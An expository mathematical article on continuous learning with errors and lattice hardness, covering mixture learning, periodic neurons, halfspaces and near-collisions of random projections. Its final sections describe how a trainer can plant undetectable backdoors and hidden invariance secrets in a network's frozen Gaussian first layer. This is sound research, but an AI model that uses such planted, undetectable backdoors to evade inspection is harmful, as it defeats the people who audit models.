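| Bruna and colleagues | no polynomial-time quantum algorithm for worst-case lattice problems | about $\sqrt n$ | polynomial in $n$ |
| Gupte and colleagues | no polynomial-time algorithm for LWE | $n^{\varepsilon}$ | polynomial in $n$ |
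| Gupte and colleagues | no subexponential algorithm for LWE, even with subexponentially small advantage | $(\log n)^{1+\varepsilon}$ | polynomial in $n$ |
| Gupte and colleagues | no subexponential algorithm for LWE with noticeable advantage | $(\log n)^{1/2+\varepsilon}$ | polynomial in $\log n$ |

In each row, $\varepsilon$ can be any positive constant. The results in the last two rows need subexponential hardness because the data have far more dimensions than the LWE problem. If the LWE secret has $\ell$ unknowns, the data have $n = 2^{\ell^{\delta}}$ dimensions for some $\delta$ below 1. A learner that runs in time polynomial in $n$ then takes time $2^{O(\ell^{\delta})}$, so it would give a subexponential attack on LWE, which polynomial hardness does not rule out.

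The bounds are nearly the best possible for mixtures of this shape. The covariance algorithm handles them in about $2^{O(g^2)}$ time, which is only slightly more than polynomial when $g$ is close to $\sqrt{\log n}$. Gupte and coauthors describe another method that tries every sparse direction and needs far fewer samples.

For general mixtures, a gap remains between a constant number of components, where polynomial-time algorithms exist, and about $\sqrt{\log n}$ components, where the hardness results begin. Diakonikolas et al. constructed a different layered distribution, with $g$ unequally spaced components, that matches the first $2g-1$ moments of a Gaussian. Statistical query algorithms need $n^{\Omega(g)}$ queries to learn it, which suggests that learning is hard even when the number of components grows slowly. As of 2022, it was not known whether the distribution is also hard for other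 algorithms to learn, or whether that hardness could be proved from a lattice assumption.

### Single periodic neurons

CLWE also gives a very small model that is hard to learn. Min Jae Song, Ilias Zadik and Joan Bruna considered in 2021 a single neuron that maps an input $y$ to

$$\cos(2\pi\gamma\langle y, w\rangle).$$

Anyone who knows $w$ can compute the output with one inner product and one cosine. Replacing $z$ with $\cos(2\pi z)$ turns a CLWE sample into a training example for this neuron. The reduction modulo 1 doesn't change the label, because the cosine repeats whenever $z$ increases by 1. The CLWE error becomes a small error in the label. For example, the first sample above, (0.5, −0.2) with 0.71, gives the label −0.25, while the neuron's exact output is −0.31.

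If $z$ is uniformly random instead, the label is independent of the input. No learner can then do better on average than always answering 0, which gives a mean squared error of 1/2. A learner that did noticeably better on fresh examples would therefore solve decision CLWE. The learner may output any function, so the result does not depend on its training method or architecture.

Song, Zadik and Bruna's result applies to frequencies $\gamma$ of at least about $\sqrt n$ and assumes only polynomial hardness of lattice problems. Gupte and colleagues point out that their reduction extends the result to frequencies almost as low as $\log n$ if LWE is hard for subexponential algorithms. The reduction also covers neurons that depend on only a few of the input's coordinates. At constant frequencies, the covariance argument shows that the corresponding homogeneous problem is easy, so the hardness depends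 on rapid oscillation.

### Halfspaces with arbitrary label noise

Unlike the periodic neuron, which is an unusual model, a halfspace is one of the simplest classifiers. It computes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs +1 or −1 according to the sum's sign. If some halfspace classifies all examples correctly, an efficient algorithm can find a nearly perfect classifier. In $M$ dimensions, this remains possible when the best halfspace misclassifies a fraction of about $(\log M)/M$ of the examples.

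In agnostic learning, the wrong labels may follow any pattern. Tiegel proves that, under a lattice assumption, no algorithm with running time polynomial in $M$ then reaches an error noticeably below 1/2, even if the best halfspace has an error of only

$$e^{-(\log M)^{1-c}}$$

for a constant $c$ between 0 and 1. With $c = 1/2$ and $M$ equal to a million, the formula gives 2.4%. A very good classifier exists, yet an efficient learner does no better than a coin. This holds whatever kind of classifier the learner outputs.

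The hard examples come from two layered distributions with the same secret direction $w$. The first keeps CLWE samples with $z$ near 0, labeled +1, and the second keeps those with $z$ near 1/2, labeled −1. With $\gamma = 5$, the positive layers lie at multiples of 0.2 along $w$, and the negative ones lie halfway between, at 0.1, 0.3 and so on. Each distribution looks Gaussian to an efficient algorithm, so the labels look random.

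Someone who knows $w$ can separate the layers with a polynomial in $\langle y,w\rangle$ that changes sign between neighbouring layers. A polynomial of degree $d$ can change sign $d$ times, enough for the central layers that hold nearly all the data. To turn the polynomial into a halfspace, Tiegel replaces each input with the list of all products of at most $d$ of its coordinates. For two coordinates and degree 2, the list is

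$$1,\; y_1,\; y_2,\; y_1^2,\; y_1y_2,\; y_2^2,$$

and any polynomial of degree 2 is a weighted sum of these six numbers.

The list has up to $n^d$ entries, which is more than polynomial in $n$, so a learner that is efficient for inputs of length $M$ may take time subexponential in $n$. The theorem therefore requires GapSVP or SIVP to be hard for subexponential-time algorithms, although its short statement mentions hardness without specifying the running time.

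The long lists of products are far from Gaussian, and the problem is easier on Gaussian inputs. An algorithm that Kalai, Klivans, Mansour and Servedio published in 2008 comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best halfspace's error in time $M^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$. This is polynomial for any fixed $\varepsilon$, but halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples the exponent. Tiegel proves that this is nearly optimal under the same lattice assumption, because the exponent must be at least about $1/\varepsilon^{2-c}$ for every constant $c > 0$, up to a logarithmic factor. For classifiers based on polynomials of degree $d$, the algorithm's exponent is $d^2/\varepsilon^4$ and the lower bound is close to $d^2/\varepsilon^2$, so the optimal exponent is not known.

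Earlier proofs of similar bounds relied on less well-founded assumptions. Daniely proved the result for arbitrary inputs in 2016 from an assumption about random logical formulas. Other proofs used learning parity with noise, which is LWE with $q = 2$, a case that Regev's theorem does not cover. Tiegel's bounds are about as strong as the earlier ones and follow from the hardness of worst-case lattice problems.

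If LWE is hard, learning halfspaces remains hard even when the noise is restricted to the Massart model, in which each label is flipped with a probability that may vary from point to point but never exceeds a fixed bound below 1/2. Diakonikolas, Kane, Manurangsi and Ren showed this using the reduction by Gupte's group.

### Classifiers that resist small changes

Bubeck, Lee, Price and Razenshteyn asked in 2019 whether a classification task could have a classifier that withstands small malicious changes to its inputs, even though no efficient algorithm can learn one. They used layers with unequal spacing to construct a task where statistical query algorithms cannot efficiently learn such a classifier, and asked whether the task was hard for all efficient algorithms. A version of the task that uses the evenly spaced layers of homogeneous CLWE is hard under a lattice assumption.

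With a single secret direction, the classifier withstands only tiny changes. The layers are at most about $1/\sqrt n$ apart, so an attacker can push a point from one layer to another by moving it that far. Bruna and colleagues therefore extended the theorem to $m$ orthogonal secret directions. The data then lie near a grid, and the relevant distance grows to about $\sqrt m/\gamma$, which is close to a constant when $m$ is close to $n$.

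The proof adds the secret directions one at a time. If an algorithm could distinguish data with $m$ secret directions from Gaussian data, it would have to distinguish the data before and after at least one of the $m$ steps. It would then solve the single-direction problem with at least $1/m$ of its original advantage.

### Dimensions and data in practice

The bounds with very few components give little assurance of hardness for datasets of realistic size. If the data has a million dimensions (about $2^{20}$) and $\delta = 0.9$ in the formula $n = 2^{\ell^\delta}$, the underlying LWE problem has only about 28 unknowns, far too few to be hard. In the version that needs only polynomial hardness, with $n = \ell^2$, a million dimensions correspond to 1,000 unknowns, but the mixture then has several hundred components, ignoring constant factors.

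The hard distributions are also very specific. Their component centres all lie on one line, evenly spaced and very close together compared with the width of the components in other directions. The theorems do not cover data that form well-separated clusters or labels that a halfspace fits perfectly. The proofs also give no reason to think that photographs or text contain a secret layered direction.

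The theorems are more directly relevant when someone plants the direction deliberately. In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir planted a backdoor in a model built on random features by drawing the features from a layered distribution instead of a Gaussian one. According to Gupte and colleagues, sparse directions and smaller values of $\gamma$ reduce both the size of the change that triggers such a backdoor and the number of input coordinates the change affects.

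## Why near-collisions of a random projection are hard to find

The Gaussian vectors of CLWE can also form the columns of a random matrix that compresses data. The hardness of CLWE then limits what an efficient algorithm can do with the matrix, even when every entry is public. The networks in the 2026 theorem of Bogdanov and colleagues begin with such a matrix.

### Projections that keep distances

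Let $A$ be a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, where $m$ is far below $n$ and the entries are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss projection maps a vector $x$ of $n$ numbers to the $m$ numbers $Ax/\sqrt m$. Johnson and Lindenstrauss proved in 1984 that projections like this roughly preserve lengths. In the Gaussian version, someone first fixes a finite set $S$ of vectors and then draws $A$. With probability at least 2/3, every $x$ in $S$ satisfies

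$$(1-\varepsilon)\|x\| \le \|Ax\|/\sqrt m \le (1+\varepsilon)\|x\|,$$

provided that $m$ is at least a constant times $\log|S|/\varepsilon^2$. Applied to the differences between data points, this means that the projection roughly preserves distances. For example, $m = 1000$ is enough to keep all distances among a million points accurate to within 20%, with a failure probability below one in ten thousand. The original dimension $n$ can be as large as one likes.

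The guarantee fails if someone chooses the points after seeing $A$. Because $n$ exceeds $m$, $Ax = 0$ has nonzero solutions, and two inputs that differ by one of them have the same image, however far apart they are. Keeping $A$ secret may not help, since Hardt and Woodruff showed in 2013 that an adversary with very limited access to the projection can reconstruct enough of it to find such inputs.

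In *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (2025), Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues ask what remains of the guarantee if the inputs must be whole numbers from a bounded range, like the pixel values of an image. Both restrictions are necessary. Suppose $A$ has the single row (0.83, 0.71, 0.62, 0.54, 0.40).

- The vector (0.71, −0.83, 0, 0, 0) gives exactly 0, but its entries are not whole numbers.
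- The vector (71, −83, 0, 0, 0) also gives 0, but its entries are large.
- With entries limited to −1, 0 and 1, no nonzero vector gets closer to 0 than 0.02. One that reaches this is (1, 1, −1, −1, −1), since 0.83 + 0.71 = 1.54 and 0.62 + 0.54 + 0.40 = 1.56.

A near-collision is a pair of different inputs whose outputs are within a stated small distance of each other. Since $Ax_1 - Ax_2 = A(x_1 - x_2)$, finding a near-collision among inputs with integer entries from 0 to $B$ means finding a nonzero vector $x$ with integer entries from $-B$ to $B$ for which $Ax$ is within that distance of zero.

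### Near-collisions exist

A counting argument like the one for SIS shows that such vectors exist. With $n = 1000$, $m = 50$ and inputs made of zeros and ones, each output coordinate lies in an interval of length about 800. Cutting each interval into $2^{20} - 1$ equal pieces gives fewer than $2^{1000}$ combinations of pieces. There are $2^{1000}$ inputs, so two of them must have outputs in the same piece in every coordinate. These outputs differ by less than 0.001 in each coordinate, while typical differences are around 20.

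Theorists study the search for such vectors under two names. In number balancing, $m = 1$: given $n$ random Gaussian numbers $a_1, \dots, a_n$, find coefficients $x_i$ from −1, 0 and 1, not all 0, with

$$|a_1x_1 + \dots + a_nx_n| \le \kappa\sqrt n.$$

The version that allows only 1 and −1 is called number partitioning, because it divides the numbers into two groups with nearly equal sums. The symmetric perceptron problem extends this task to $m$ rows at once, and requires every coordinate of $Ax$ to be at most $\kappa\sqrt n$ in absolute value. Random signs give coordinates of about $\sqrt n$, so $\kappa$ measures how small the solution's coordinates must be by comparison.

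*Strong Low Degree Hardness for the Number Partitioning Problem* (2025) describes a practical use, which is dividing trial participants into treatment and control groups with similar characteristics. Each column of $A$ then represents a participant, each row represents a characteristic such as age, and each participant's sign determines their group.

To estimate the smallest possible $\kappa$, fix a vector $x$ of signs. Each coordinate of $Ax$ is Gaussian with variance $n$ and lies within $\kappa\sqrt n$ of zero with probability about $0.8\kappa$. The expected number of solutions is therefore about

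$$2^n(0.8\kappa)^m,$$

which falls below 1 when $\kappa$ is about $1.25\cdot 2^{-n/m}$. Below that value there is probably no solution. A large expected number does not by itself prove that solutions usually exist, but Aubin, Perkins and Zdeborová, and others after them, showed that they do almost down to this value. If entries up to $B$ are allowed, $2B+1$ replaces 2 as the base.

### What efficient algorithms find

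For number partitioning, nobody has substantially improved on a method that Karmarkar and Karp published in 1982. It repeatedly replaces the two largest numbers with their difference, which amounts to putting them in opposite groups. On the five numbers above, it proceeds as follows:

1. 0.83 − 0.71 = 0.12, leaving 0.62, 0.54, 0.40 and 0.12
2. 0.62 − 0.54 = 0.08, leaving 0.40, 0.12 and 0.08
3. 0.40 − 0.12 = 0.28, leaving 0.28 and 0.08
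4. 0.28 − 0.08 = 0.20

The result, 0.20, is ten times the optimum. On $n$ random numbers, the method reaches $\kappa = 2^{-\Theta(\log^2 n)}$, with logarithms in base 2. For a million numbers, ignoring constants, this is about $2^{-400}$, while solutions exist with $\kappa$ of about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$.

When $A$ has many rows, the best known efficient algorithms go back to Bansal and Spencer. The version in the 2025 paper by Bogdanov and colleagues reads the columns of $A$ one at a time and adds each to a running total or subtracts it, whichever makes the total shorter.

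Suppose the total has length $L$. The part of the new column that points along the total has an average size of 0.8, and choosing the right sign makes it reduce the length. The rest of the column is perpendicular to the total and always adds to the length. On average, $L^2$ changes by

$$-1.6L + m.$$

The length therefore tends to shrink when $L$ exceeds $0.63m$ and grow when it is smaller, so it settles near $0.63m$ however many columns follow. Dividing by $\sqrt{mn}$, the typical length for random signs, gives $\kappa \approx 0.63\sqrt{m/n}$. With $m = 50$ and $n = 1000$, random signs give a length of about 224 and the algorithm reaches about 31, although vectors of length about 0.0002 exist.

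Larger entries in $x$ help the algorithm. It can use $B$ and $-B$ for most columns, then repeatedly halve the step size down to 1. The final length of $Ax$ is still proportional to $m$, but $x$ is about $B$ times longer, so the ratio of the length of $Ax$ to the length of $x$ falls by a factor of about $B$.

### Using near-collisions to break CLWE

A reduction from CLWE shows that, for small enough $\kappa$, a better algorithm than these would also solve worst-case lattice problems. Without this reduction, the gap between the near-collisions that exist and those these algorithms find could mean only that nobody has thought of a better algorithm.

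In this application, CLWE has dimension $m$, and the columns $a_1, \dots, a_n$ of $A$ are the Gaussian vectors of its $n$ samples. With a secret $s$ of length $\gamma$, the numbers that come with them are

$$b_j = \langle s, a_j\rangle + e_j \bmod 1,$$

where the errors $e_j$ have standard deviation $\beta$. The prover must tell the list $b = (b_1, \dots, b_n)$ from random numbers, all written as values between −1/2 and 1/2.

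Suppose an efficient algorithm F, given only $A$, finds a nonzero $x$ of whole numbers from $-B$ to $B$ with

$$\|Ax\| < \kappa\sqrt m\,\|x\|.$$

The prover uses F to solve CLWE:

1. She gives F the matrix $A$ and receives $x$. If $x$ does not meet the conditions, she answers "random".
2. She computes $\langle b, x\rangle = b_1x_1 + \dots + b_nx_n$ modulo 1.
3. If the result lies between −1/4 and 1/4, she answers "CLWE". Otherwise she answers "random".

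Suppose $b$ is random. F is not given $b$, so its output $x$ does not depend on $b$. Some entry $x_j$ is a nonzero whole number, so $b_jx_j$ is uniformly random modulo 1, and so is the whole sum. The test in step 3 therefore succeeds half the time.

If $b$ comes from CLWE, the whole-number parts that the reduction modulo 1 removed remain whole after multiplication by the entries of $x$. They therefore drop out, and

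$$\langle b, x\rangle = \langle s, Ax\rangle + \langle e, x\rangle \bmod 1.$$

Both terms on the right are small, so $\langle b, x\rangle$ is close to a whole number.

The five numbers above make a small example with $m = 1$. With the secret $s = 3$ and errors of at most 0.01, $b$ could be (0.48, 0.14, −0.14, −0.37, 0.19). For $x = (1,1,-1,-1,-1)$, the signed sum of the entries of $b$ is 0.48 + 0.14 + 0.14 + 0.37 − 0.19 = 0.94, which is −0.06 modulo 1. Since $Ax = -0.02$, this equals $3 \cdot Ax$ exactly, because the errors happen to cancel.

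To see how small $\kappa$ must be, one has to track three lengths:

- The vector $x$ has $n$ entries of size at most $B$, so its length is at most $B\sqrt n$.
- The errors are independent of $x$, so $\langle e, x\rangle$ is Gaussian with standard deviation $\beta\|x\|$, which is at most $\beta B\sqrt n$.
- The secret points in a random direction that is independent of $Ax$. In $m$ dimensions, the inner product of $s$ and $Ax$ is therefore typically about $\gamma\|Ax\|/\sqrt m$, which is at most $\gamma\kappa B\sqrt n$.

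The total is at most on the order of $(\gamma\kappa + \beta)B\sqrt n$. Bogdanov's group takes

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{B\,n^{1/2+\varepsilon}}, \qquad \gamma = n^{\varepsilon/2}, \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{Bn}$$

for any constant $\varepsilon > 0$. The secret's contribution is then about $n^{-\varepsilon/2}$ and the errors' about $n^{-1/2}$. Both tend to zero, so for large $n$ the test succeeds at least 99% of the time. If F finds a suitable $x$ in two thirds of all cases, the prover answers "CLWE" about 66% of the time for CLWE samples and 33% of the time for random numbers.

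For $m = 1000$, $n = 10^6$, $B = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 1/2$, $x$ has length at most 1,000 and $Ax$ has length at most 0.032. The secret has length about 32 and contributes about 0.03 to the sum, and the errors contribute about 0.001, so the sum is well inside the interval from −1/4 to 1/4.

The proof relies on the hardness of CLWE at low densities, which Gupte et al. proved assuming LWE is hard. If CLWE were known to be hard only for $\gamma$ of about $2\sqrt m$, $\kappa$ would have to be smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt m$.

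### A direct route from worst-case lattices

Vafa and Vaikuntanathan's *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices* (2025) had already proved a similar result without CLWE. It adapts Micciancio and Regev's version of Ajtai's reduction. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the prover's blurred lattice points were at 18, 31 and 42 in an interval of length 60, and she gave the solver the number of the piece containing each one. In the adapted version, she gives the solver each point's position as a fraction of the interval (0.30, 0.517 and 0.70).

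Suppose the solver returns (1, 1, −1). The fractions combine to 0.117, or 7 on the original scale. The noise terms 3, −4 and 2 combine to −3, and subtracting this leaves 7 + 3 = 10, the same lattice vector as before. The closer the solver gets the combination to zero, the less it adds to the length of the new vector. To turn the uniform fractions into Gaussian numbers, the prover adds random whole numbers and rescales, as in the reduction from LWE to CLWE. This changes the combination only by vectors already in the lattice.

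This direct reduction needs a weaker assumption than the proof through CLWE. It keeps the lattice dimension at $m$ and assumes only that search problems such as SIVP are hard for classical computers. The proof through CLWE relies on the worst-case theorems for LWE, which either use a quantum step or start from lattices of smaller dimension.

The result also holds when the entries of $A$ are uniform between 0 and 1, and it covers solvers that succeed with any noticeable probability.

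Vafa and Vaikuntanathan conclude that Bansal and Spencer's algorithm is nearly optimal. Under the lattice assumption, no efficient algorithm reaches $\kappa = (m/n)^{1/2+\varepsilon}$ for any constant $\varepsilon > 0$, compared with the algorithm's $(m/n)^{1/2}$. Their proof, however, needs $n$ to be a large power of $m$:

$$n \ge \left(8\,m^{3/2+\varepsilon}\ln m\right)^{1/\varepsilon}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is more than $m^{16}$. When $n$ is only moderately larger than $m$, the CLWE proof leaves a gap of about $\sqrt m$ between the lengths it rules out and those the algorithm achieves. In the example with a million columns, the algorithm finds an $x$ for which $Ax$ has length about 630, while the proof applies only to lengths below about 32, even with $\varepsilon$ close to 0. No one knows whether an efficient algorithm could reach the lengths in between.

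### Why a single row needs a stronger assumption

The CLWE argument does not cover number balancing, because with $m = 1$ the secret is a single number of moderate size, which anyone can find by trying closely spaced values. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan instead start from a lattice of some dimension $d$ and use the Chinese remainder theorem to pack the $d$ coordinates of each position into one number.

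For $d = 2$ and the primes 3 and 5, a position rounded to (2/3, 4/5) is packed as 14/15, because 14 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 4 when divided by 5. Adding packed numbers modulo 1 adds their coordinates modulo 1. A packed total of 1/15 unpacks to (1/3, 1/5), and with large primes both coordinates would be small.

The method needs $d$ primes somewhat larger than $n$, so their product is at least about $n^d$. The solver's total must be about as small as one over this product, or unpacking it gives large coordinates, so $\kappa$ must be around $n^{-d} = 2^{-d\log n}$.

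The reduction runs in time polynomial in $n$ and solves the lattice problem within a factor of about $n$. Known algorithms achieve a factor of roughly $2^{\sqrt d}$ in roughly $2^{\sqrt d}$ time, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponents, so the reduction outperforms them only when $d$ is larger than about $(\log n)^2$. Substituting this value of $d$ gives $\kappa = 2^{-(\log n)^3}$, so the theorem applies only when the exponent of $\log n$ in $\kappa$ exceeds 3.

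Vafa and Vaikuntanathan state two assumptions, each about three worst-case problems: SIVP, estimating how far a point in space can be from the lattice, and finding a lattice point reasonably close to a given target.

- **Polynomial hardness:** for every polynomial approximation factor, at least one of the three problems takes more than polynomial time.
- **Subexponential hardness:** for every constant $\varepsilon > 0$ and the approximation factor $2^{d^{1/2-\varepsilon}}$, at least one of the three takes time $2^{\omega(d^{1/2-\varepsilon})}$, meaning that the exponent grows faster than $d^{1/2-\varepsilon}$.

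Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) use these results in the following form: for any constant $\varepsilon > 0$, every efficient randomised algorithm has only a negligible probability of finding a nonzero $x$ with entries from $-B$ to $B$ that satisfies the bound in the table.

| | Many rows | One row |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes covered | $n$ and $B$ at most polynomial in $m$ | $m = 1$, $B$ at most polynomial in $n$ |
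| Hard to achieve | every coordinate of $Ax$ at most $m^{-\varepsilon}$ | $\lvert\langle a, x\rangle\rvert$ at most $2^{-(\log n)^{3+\varepsilon}}$ |
| Lattice assumption | polynomial hardness | subexponential hardness |
| Smallest $\kappa$ with solutions | about $2^{-n/m}$ | about $2^{-n}$ |
| Smallest $\kappa$ found efficiently ($B = 1$) | about $\sqrt{m/n}$ | $2^{-\Theta(\log^2 n)}$ |

The condition for many rows means that $m$ must be at least some fixed power of $n$, such as $\sqrt n$ or $n^{0.1}$.

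A small improvement in lattice algorithms could refute the assumption for one row. An algorithm that achieved a factor of $2^{d^{0.4}}$ in time $2^{d^{0.4}}$ would do so, while the polynomial assumption could still hold. The theorem for one row also covers almost no range at moderate sizes. At $n = 1024$, $(\log n)^3$ is 1,000, and solutions exist only down to about $2^{-1024}$. The range is much wider at $n = 2^{20}$, where the two exponents are 8,000 and about a million.

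### Evidence from the geometry of solutions

Before these reductions, the main evidence for hardness came from the way solutions are arranged. In the perceptron problem, the 2025 paper by Bogdanov and colleagues extends earlier work by Gamarnik, Kızıldağ, Perkins and Xu to entries up to $B$. It proves that when $\kappa$ is below about

$$\frac1B\sqrt{\frac{m}{n\log(n/m)}},$$

there is a range of angles such that, for most matrices, no group of solutions of a certain size has all its pairwise angles in that range. This is called an overlap gap property.

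The gap rules out many algorithms that read one column at a time. Suppose such an algorithm is run on several matrices that share their first $t$ columns and have independent columns after that. When $t = n$, the matrices are identical and so are the outputs. As $t$ decreases, the angles between the outputs grow in small steps, so at some point they all enter the forbidden range. If the algorithm always succeeded, these outputs would form a group of solutions that the gap shows does not exist, so the algorithm must sometimes fail. The proof also requires the length of the output to be nearly predictable, as it is for the greedy algorithm above.

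This argument needs no unproved assumption and comes much closer to the algorithm's $\sqrt{m/n}$ than the CLWE proof does. For one row, however, Gamarnik and Kızıldağ found the gap only when $\kappa$ is below about $2^{-\sqrt{n\log n}}$, which is far smaller than the lattice theorem requires. *Strong Low Degree Hardness for the Number Partitioning Problem* adds evidence of hardness for algorithms based on low-degree polynomials.

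None of these results rules out other kinds of algorithm. Zadik, Song, Wein and Bruna showed in 2022 that lattice-based methods can outperform sum-of-squares, a powerful general family of algorithms, on a clustering problem. Gamarnik wrote in 2021 that a worst-case reduction would be the most compelling evidence that such problems are hard. Unlike the overlap gap, such a reduction applies to every efficient algorithm, though only under the lattice assumption.

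### Projections that face an adversary

An adversary who knows $A$ can try to violate the distance guarantee by stretching distances or shrinking them. With overwhelming probability, $\|Ax\|$ is at most $3\sqrt n\,\|x\|$ for every $x$, so even an adversary with unlimited time cannot stretch the distance between two points by a factor of more than $3\sqrt{n/m}$. Shrinking distances is possible in principle, and only the hardness of finding near-collisions prevents it.

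Bogdanov and colleagues turn this into a hash function that accepts vectors of whole numbers from 0 to $B$, multiplies them by $A/\sqrt m$ and rounds the result to a fine grid. The output is shorter than the input if $n$ is sufficiently larger than $m$. If no efficient algorithm can find an $x$ that the projection shrinks by a factor of $\kappa$, then no efficient adversary can find two inputs whose hashes are less than $\kappa/2$ times as far apart as the inputs. The distortion, which is the largest allowed stretching divided by the smallest allowed shrinking, is

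$$\frac{8}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac nm}.$$

If the greedy algorithm is the best possible, the distortion is about $Bn/m$, ignoring constants and logarithms. For greyscale images with a million pixels and $m = 100{,}000$, this is about 2,550. This guarantee is loose, but distances between different images of this size range from 1 to 255,000, so it still separates very different images from nearly identical ones.

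The lattice theorem alone does not give this much. It requires $\kappa$ to be slightly below $1/(B\sqrt n)$, which makes the distortion larger than $Bn/\sqrt m$. Since $m < n$, the distortion exceeds $B\sqrt n$, the largest possible distance between two inputs, so the bound on it is vacuous. The lattice assumption still implies that no efficient adversary can find two inputs with the same hash.

One suggestion is that such functions might one day help with semantic embeddings, which represent texts or images as vectors so that similar meanings lie close together. Attackers have constructed inputs with unrelated meanings but nearly identical embeddings. A projection that resists near-collisions would protect only the compression step. Someone would still need to design a first step that turns differences in meaning into distances without introducing collisions.

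## A hidden ability in a neural network that only its trainer can use

If the lattice assumption holds, nobody who receives a large random Gaussian matrix can efficiently find its closest near-collisions. A theorem that Bogdanov and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 shows that a trainer who generates the matrix herself can know such a near-collision, because she draws it together with the matrix instead of searching for it afterwards. The theorem also shows that she keeps this advantage when the matrix becomes the first layer of a deep network.

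### Conditions on the network

Let $A$ be the first layer, a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, and let $g$ be all the later layers together, so that the network computes $M(x) = g(Ax)$. The number of rows must be small compared with $n$ but at least some fixed power of it, such as $\sqrt n$. The theorem sets three further conditions:

1. The entries of $A$ are independent Gaussians, and training leaves them unchanged.
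2. The later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances by much.
3. The inputs are vectors of whole numbers from a bounded range.

The proof needs the first condition because the hardness results for near-collisions concern Gaussian matrices. If training adjusted $A$, its entries would no longer be independent Gaussians, and the proof would not apply. Machine-learning researchers had other reasons to freeze a random first layer long before this theorem. Rahimi and Recht proposed learning on top of random features in 2007, and a Gaussian layer that compresses its input is a Johnson–Lindenstrauss projection, which roughly preserves the distances between data points. Bogdanov and colleagues chose Gaussian entries mainly to simplify the analysis and suspect that other compressing matrices would also work.

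The second condition means that there are positive numbers $\ell$ and $L$ with

$$\ell\,\|u-v\| \le \|g(u)-g(v)\| \le L\,\|u-v\|$$

for all $u$ and $v$. The ratio $L/\ell$ is the distortion of the later layers. The upper bound ensures that two inputs with nearly equal first-layer outputs also have nearly equal final outputs, so the trainer's secret works for the whole network. The lower bound prevents the later layers from creating near-collisions of their own, which outsiders might easily find.

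This excludes some common designs. The activation function ReLU replaces every negative number with 0, so it maps (−1, −2) and (−3, −5) to the same point. A variant called leaky ReLU satisfies the condition because it multiplies negative numbers by a small slope, 0.01 by default in the software library PyTorch. The later weight matrices must not reduce the dimension, since a matrix that does so sends some nonzero vectors to zero. An ordinary classifier does not qualify because it ends by reducing hundreds of numbers to one score per class, but a model that outputs a long embedding vector can. The theorem does not cover today's large language models because their developers train the first layer along with the others.

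Some engineers limit stretching anyway, because it makes a network harder to fool with small changes to its input.

The third condition comes from the hardness results for near-collisions, since without it anyone could find exact collisions by linear algebra.

### What the secret does

The secret $z$ is a vector of $n$ entries, each 1 or −1. For every input $x$, the network's outputs at $x$ and $x + z$ are almost equal. Adding $z$ changes each first-layer coordinate by at most a constant times $\sqrt n \cdot 2^{-n/m}$, which is about the smallest change that any vector of signs can produce. A random vector of signs would change each coordinate by about $\sqrt n$.

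Researchers call such a pair an invariance-based adversarial example, because the output stays the same when it should change. Most work on adversarial examples concerns the opposite failure, in which a tiny change to the input changes the output drastically. Bogdanov and colleagues warn that invariance-based examples could cause false negatives or false positives in sensitive systems.

The ability is narrow, however. The trainer cannot choose what the network outputs, and a change of 1 in every pixel should have little effect on a good image model anyway, because people cannot see it. Adding a multiple of the secret changes the image more, but the bound on the change in the output grows only in proportion.

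The theorem is interesting because the trainer has a partner for every input, while nobody else can efficiently find even one comparable pair.

### How large the advantage is

The strength of the secret is the closest near-collision others can provably not reach, divided by the distance the secret achieves. Two bounds determine it:

- **The trainer:** each of the $m$ coordinates of $Az$ is at most about $\sqrt n\cdot 2^{-n/m}$, so the length of $Az$ is at most $\sqrt m$ times that. The later layers stretch it by a factor of at most $L$.
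- **Everyone else:** no efficient algorithm can bring every coordinate of $Ax$ below $m^{-\varepsilon}$, for any constant $\varepsilon > 0$. The later layers multiply distances by at least $\ell$.

Dividing the second distance by the first gives a strength of at least a constant times

$$\frac{\ell}{L}\cdot\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt n\; m^{1/2+\varepsilon}}.$$

The most important term is $2^{n/m}$. Halving the number of rows squares it.

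For a network of $d$ layers with leaky ReLU activations of slope $\rho$, the distortion depends on the weight matrices. The condition number of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector, divided by the smallest. If every later matrix has a condition number of at most $c$, the strength is at least a constant times

$$\frac{\rho^d}{c^{\,d-1}}\cdot\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt n\; m^{1/2+\varepsilon}}.$$

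With a slope of 0.01, each layer can lose a factor of 100, so $n/m$ must grow by about 6.6 per layer to compensate, even if the matrices cause no distortion. Deep networks can still meet this requirement when $n$ is large enough. With $m = \sqrt n$ and $d = n^{1/4}$, the strength grows exponentially in $\sqrt n$, even if $c$ is as large as $2^{n^{1/5}}$.

A single-row version has strength $2^n \cdot \ell/L$ divided by roughly $2^{(\log n)^{3+\varepsilon}}$. It requires the subexponential lattice assumption instead of the polynomial one.

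These formulas compare absolute distances between outputs. Outsiders may choose inputs that are closer together or farther apart than the trainer's, so one could instead divide each output distance by the distance between the two inputs. Bogdanov and colleagues note that this changes the strength by at most a factor of about $B\sqrt n$, where $B$ is the largest allowed entry. This factor is usually small compared with $2^{n/m}$.

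### Why others cannot compute it

The proof converts any successful attack on the network into an algorithm that finds near-collisions of a random matrix. Suppose an efficient attacker reads all the weights and finds two different inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ whose outputs are within distance $\delta$ of each other. The prover starts with a Gaussian matrix $A$ that contains no planted secret.

1. She uses $A$ as the first layer and trains the later layers exactly as the trainer would.
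2. She gives the complete network to the attacker and receives $x_1$ and $x_2$.
3. She outputs $x = x_1 - x_2$.

The result is a nonzero vector of whole numbers between $-2B$ and $2B$. Because the later layers multiply distances by at least $\ell$, the length of $Ax$ is at most $\delta/\ell$. If $\delta$ is at most $\ell m^{-\varepsilon}$, every coordinate of $Ax$ is at most $m^{-\varepsilon}$, so the prover has found a near-collision, which is computationally infeasible under the lattice assumption.

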